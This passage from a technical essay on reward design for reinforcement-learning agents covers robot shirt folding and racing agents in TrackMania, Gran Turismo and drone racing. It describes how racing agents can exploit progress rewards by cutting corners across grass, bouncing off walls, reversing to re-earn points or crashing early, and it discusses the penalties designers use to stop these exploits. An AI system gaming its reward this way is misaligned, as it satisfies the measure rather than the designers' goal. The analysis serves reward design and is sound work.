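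SARM sorted 35 of 36 robot attempts correctly, and ReWiND sorted 27. SARM's error on held-out demonstrations was also lower (0.009 against 0.019), but the researchers measured error against stage-based labels, which favours SARM. The robot attempts are better evidence, though there were few of them.

Chen and colleagues used the scores to weight recorded actions for a policy to copy. An action counts fully if progress rises by more than a threshold over the next short stretch, partly if it rises by less, and not at all if it falls. The resulting policy folded flat shirts in 83% of trials and crumpled ones in 67%, compared with 8% and 0% for ordinary copying. Because the policy learned from fixed recordings, it could not search for states that SARM scores too highly, so the results don't show that the score would be safe as a reward for trial-and-error learning.

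Stage labels remove the effect of how long the expert spent on each stage, but labels within a stage still depend on time. Stage labels also require annotators and an agreed list of stages. Chen and colleagues discarded demonstrations that lacked any of the stages or contained serious mistakes. An agent that finds a good way to skip a stage therefore reaches states in an order that is missing from the estimator's training data. If the estimator assigns the wrong stage, the error can be as large as that stage's share of the task, and a faster method may be scored as a setback.

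## Observed systems: racing agents paid for distance along a track or recorded lap

Measuring progress is one of the main difficulties in robot manipulation, but a racing program that knows a car's coordinates can calculate how far round the track the car is, so it doesn't need a learned progress score. Speed is the goal of the task, and crashes are easy to count. If a racing agent behaves badly, the likely causes are the reward formula, the rules it leaves out and the information the agent receives.

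### Counting the points of a recorded lap

In TMRL's *Autonomous racing in Trackmania*, Yann Bouteiller and Edouard Geze describe a position reward that needs only one demonstration. TrackMania is a computer game in which players try to set the fastest time on a track. Someone drives the track once, and a program divides the recorded path into equally spaced points. The agent acts 20 times a second, and its reward at each step is the number of points it has passed since the previous step. If the points were half a metre apart, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would earn a reward of 3 per step.

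The recorded driver doesn't have to be good, as long as the recording follows the track. The points are evenly spaced in distance, so a driver who takes two minutes and one who takes forty seconds produce the same points if they follow the same path. If the points were labelled by time, as is common in robotics, the slow driver's hesitations would change the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Elastic Time Steps* (2024), which uses TMRL's map and the same kind of reward, describes the points as forming the shortest route to the finish, but TMRL doesn't require this.

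Bouteiller and Geze had rewarded the car's raw speed in an older version of the game. They call this naive because the quickest way through a sharp bend may involve braking.

The number of points on a track is fixed, so without discounting every completed lap earns the same total reward, however long it takes. The incentive to drive faster must come from discounting or from a limit on driving time. With γ = 0.995, as in one of TMRL's sample configurations, a 30-second lap has a discounted return about 46% higher than a 45.5-second lap, if both are driven at constant speed.

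Discounting can also make an agent brake too late. A driver who slows down before a bend gives up distance now to leave the bend faster. At γ = 0.995 and 20 steps a second, distance gained five seconds later counts for only 0.61 as much, so braking that loses one metre now has to gain at least 1.65 metres then to make up for it. Linesight, a later TrackMania project, instead rewards the distance the car covers along a reference path over the next seven seconds, according to Hall of Dreams' *Trackmania I* (2024), a history of machine learning in the game. If every metre in that window counts equally, the agent has no reason to favour distance gained earlier.

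TMRL's definition of the reward doesn't specify what happens when a car skips part of the recorded path. Cutting across a loop earns all the skipped points at once if the program credits every point between the car's old and new positions, but may earn nothing if the program checks only nearby points.

The second case is a car that goes backwards. If the reward counted gains in position but ignored losses, the car could reverse, drive the same stretch again and collect the same points. A difference or best-so-far reward would give it nothing extra for the repeat.

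In TrackMania, an agent rewarded for following a recorded route could miss the fastest route the game allows, because some tracks have shortcuts. Hall of Dreams notes that TMRL's test track has one, and that human players quickly found shortcuts on all three tracks where a programmer known as Yosh had trained an agent. Those tracks had no intermediate checkpoints, so a car only had to reach the finish.

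The task reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Elastic Time Steps* accounts for time but not collisions, so an agent that hits a wall loses only the progress it would have made while recovering.

### Why the TrackMania car drove cautiously

TMRL's agent drove cautiously even though it had no penalty for collisions. When it competed against professional players on a French talk show in 2022, its average lap took about 45.5 seconds, far slower than the roughly 30 seconds that its developers had set as a superhuman target. Neinders observed in a bachelor's thesis, *Improving Trackmania Reinforcement Learning Performance*, that the car stayed in the middle of the track and took few risks near the walls.

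Neinders compared TMRL's agent with Sophy, Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, which drove much closer to the ideal line. Both systems used the same learning algorithm and rewarded progress along the track. The main difference he found was in the agents' inputs. TMRL's agent received 19 distances to the track's edges, measured on the screen, which covered only the first part of a bend. Sophy also received the shape of the next six seconds of track.

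Neinders recorded the positions of the walls, gave TMRL's agent a similar view of the track ahead, and trained it again. The thesis and Hall of Dreams give different lap times, in seconds:

| Driver | Neinders | Hall of Dreams |
|---|---|---|
| TMRL's original agent | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| Agent that can see the track ahead | 35.4 | 38.4 |
| Typical human | 38.7 (median) | 37.0 (average) |
| Fastest human | 33.8 | 34.3 |

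Hall of Dreams leaves out shortcuts, which may explain some of the disagreement. On either set of figures, the agent gained at least six seconds from better information. A car that can't see where the road goes next has to be ready to brake under any reward that values progress, so its driving style is weak evidence about the reward formula.

An agent's speed also depends on which techniques it learns. TrackMania experts slide around tight corners to preserve speed, but sliding badly is slower than not sliding at all. A progress reward therefore discourages an agent's early attempts. According to Hall of Dreams, Yosh temporarily rewarded his agent for every slide and removed that reward once the agent had mastered the technique. The agent then gradually dropped the slides that slowed it down.

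### Corner cutting and walls in Gran Turismo

For Sony's racing agents, a program projects the car's position onto the centre line of the track and rewards the distance gained along that line, so no recorded lap is needed. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this favours driving on the inside of a bend. In a right-angled bend whose centre line has a radius of 50 metres, a car that keeps to a radius of 45 metres drives 70.7 metres and is rewarded for 78.5.

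The same calculation makes it profitable to leave the track. A car that cuts across the grass at a radius of 30 metres drives only 47.1 metres for the same credit. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) includes a penalty meant to stop agents from breaking the racing rules by cutting corners:

r° = −(s_t − s_{t−1}) |v_t|,

where s is the total time the car has spent with at least three tyres outside the track limits and v is its velocity. Time multiplied by speed is distance, so the penalty is roughly the distance driven off the track, and a weight λ sets its size in the total reward.

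The λ needed to remove the advantage of cutting depends on the corner, so a weight that works on one track could fail on another. Suppose that progress is measured in metres, the car keeps the same speed on grass, and there is little discounting. In the bend above, cutting saves 23.6 metres of driving compared with the legal inside line, and the penalty is 47.1λ, so a λ above 0.5 removes the advantage. If 40 metres of grass let the car skip 300 metres of track, cutting would save 260 metres and λ would have to exceed 6.5.

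A car can also exploit walls by bouncing off them to change direction without braking. The 2024 agent has a wall penalty to prevent this, calculated like the off-course penalty but using the time in contact with a wall. The 2021 agent instead receives a penalty proportional to its speed squared whenever it touches a wall, so doubling the speed of a hit quadruples the penalty. According to both papers, a policy trained without the wall penalty could learn to save time by hitting walls.

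Racing against other cars requires more terms. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the reward components of the baseline version of Sophy:

- Progress along the centre line since the last observation.
- Penalties for leaving the course and for hitting a wall. The off-course penalty counts the time that any one tyre is off the course, which is stricter than the three tyres of the 2024 agent.
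- A fixed penalty for any collision with another car, and a second penalty that tries to work out who was at fault.
- A reward for overtaking nearby opponents, with a matching penalty for losing places.
- Penalties for large changes in steering angle and for changing direction too often.

The overtaking term works like a difference reward. An agent that lets a rival through and passes it again gains nothing if the reward and penalty are equal.

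The 2025 paper also tested a method that generates reward functions automatically. These functions generally covered progress, collisions, track violations and passing, as Sophy's reward did, but only occasionally penalized jerky steering.

These agents trained long enough to find small advantages in the rules, so their penalties are useful evidence of what a bare progress reward leaves out. They are weaker evidence about the formula itself, because Sophy differs from TMRL's agent in its game, its view of the track and at least six reward terms, and we can't attribute the difference in driving to any one of these.

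### Drone racing and the cost of a crash

In drone racing, pilots fly through a series of gates and aim for a short lap time, but lap time alone is too sparse a reward to learn from. *Time-optimal Flight in Cluttered Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same objection to a reward based only on total flight time and a collision penalty.

*Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) borrowed the centre-line reward from car racing, with straight lines between the gates as the centre line. The drone's position along a line is

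s(p) = (p − g₁) · (g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₂ − g₁‖,

where p is the drone's location and g₁ and g₂ are the centres of the previous and next gates. If the gates are 10 metres apart, a drone that has flown 4 metres forward and 3 metres to the side is at position 4.

Other systems reward the drone for getting closer to the next gate. The same drone is now 6.7 metres from that gate, so it has received a total reward of 3.3. This version gives the drone an incentive to return to the line, while the projected version does not account for sideways error.

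The crash rules also differ between systems:

- In the 2021 system, the final reward after a crash depends on the drone's distance from the gate's centre and on the gate's width, so a near miss and a wild one don't count the same.
- *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023) adds a collision penalty and a reward for passing close to the middle of a gate. Touching the ground counts as a collision, and so does crossing the plane of a gate outside its opening.
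- *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) gives the drone a bonus for completing the maximum episode length.

That bonus may help near the end of an episode. A drone with half a second left has almost no future progress to lose by crashing, like the hopping robot that threw itself forward in its last moments. A bonus at the end rewards the drone for staying in the air until then.

*SkyDreamer* (2025) removed the penalty for hitting gates. In the paper's experiments, such penalties hindered learning and were no more useful than the loss of future reward when a crash ends the episode. The drone still gets a reward for passing gates and a penalty for rotating too fast, which would blur its camera images.

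Suppose an agent acts 20 times a second with a discount factor of γ = 0.995, makes steady progress, and loses all future reward if it crashes. Its discounted future progress is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 200 steps, or ten seconds of driving. If a risky line through a corner saves 0.1 seconds, or two steps, the agent gains by taking it when the chance of getting through exceeds 200/202 = 0.990. It will therefore accept a crash risk of up to about 1%. Adding a crash penalty worth another ten seconds of progress would halve that to about 0.5%.

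The result depends on how often the agent acts, because raising the control rate without adjusting γ makes a greater risk of crashing worthwhile for the same time saved. *SkyDreamer*'s policy acts 90 times a second. At γ = 0.995, 200 steps would last 2.2 seconds, and saving 0.1 seconds would justify a 4.3% chance of crashing. Bringing that chance back to 1% would require raising γ to about 0.9989.

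In a simulator, a crash only ends the attempt, so losing future reward may be enough to deter the agent from crashing. A real crash can also break the drone, and the designer has to account for that damage separately.

*SkyDreamer* also changed what counts as a collision near the ground. The real drone takes off from a raised podium, which the simulator doesn't model properly. With the modified rule, the drone learned to climb before accelerating instead of heading straight for the first gate.

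Designers who keep a crash penalty have to check it against the other rewards. *High-speed Autonomous Racing using Trajectory-aided Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives −1 for a crash and +1 for a completed lap. If stopping safely earned 0 and there were no other rewards, the agent would risk a crash whenever its chance of finishing the lap was above 50%. The full method also rewards actions close to those of a conventional planner that follows an optimised path.

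The documentation for highway-env, a driving simulator from the Farama Foundation, warns that negative rewards may lead an agent to crash early, which is the termination bias described earlier. Most of the simulator's environments therefore rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 so that none are negative. The documentation says this is justified because shifting all rewards doesn't change the best policy, but the early crashes it warns about are a case where shifting does change it.

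### Fast laps and finished laps

*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported the first agent to beat the fastest known human lap times in that game. The agent did so in all three settings tested, which covered two cars and two tracks, after less than 73 hours of training on four game consoles and one computer. It drove alone, and the paper left the problem of unfair driving against opponents for later work.

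Neinders gives lap times for what appear to be the same three settings. In one, the agent's best lap was 1:39.408, 0.037 seconds faster than the best human's and nearly eight seconds faster than the median player's. His table puts the agent behind the best human in the third setting, which contradicts the 2020 paper.

An agent's best lap time doesn't show how often it finishes. The gap between its best and average times gives a rough idea of its reliability. TMRL's original agent was slow but consistent, averaging about 45.5 seconds with a best lap of about 44.5.

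PedroAI, another TrackMania project, shows a much wider gap between its best and average results. Its reward was the car's speed in the direction of a recorded human path, plus a bonus for finishing. Hall of Dreams reports that after 169 days of training, the agent had finished all 100 tracks in one group at least once and had earned a gold medal or better on 60 of them. But on almost every track, its average time was too slow for even a bronze medal.

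In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues tested Swift, a drone they trained in simulation and with data from real flights. Swift competed in physical races against three human champions and won several races against each. It had to be fast and stay in the air to win, so its win count combines speed and reliability and can't distinguish a slower drone from a faster one that crashes more often.

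Researchers could measure the trade-off between speed and reliability by training the same agent with several crash penalties and reporting the lap time and completion rate for each. *Balancing Progress and Safety*, a driving study, similarly compared collision rates under different rewards.

How much crash risk an agent should accept for more speed also depends on the competition. Hall of Dreams describes TrackMania's Cup of the Day, which begins with 15 minutes in which players can restart freely and only their fastest time counts. On a 45-second track, that allows at least 20 attempts, so a driver who finishes only one attempt in ten still has an 88% chance of setting a time. Players then race in up to 23 knockout rounds, where one mistake can eliminate them. A driver who avoids such a mistake in 95% of rounds would survive all 23 only 31% of the time. An agent with one fixed crash penalty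 would be equally cautious in both stages.
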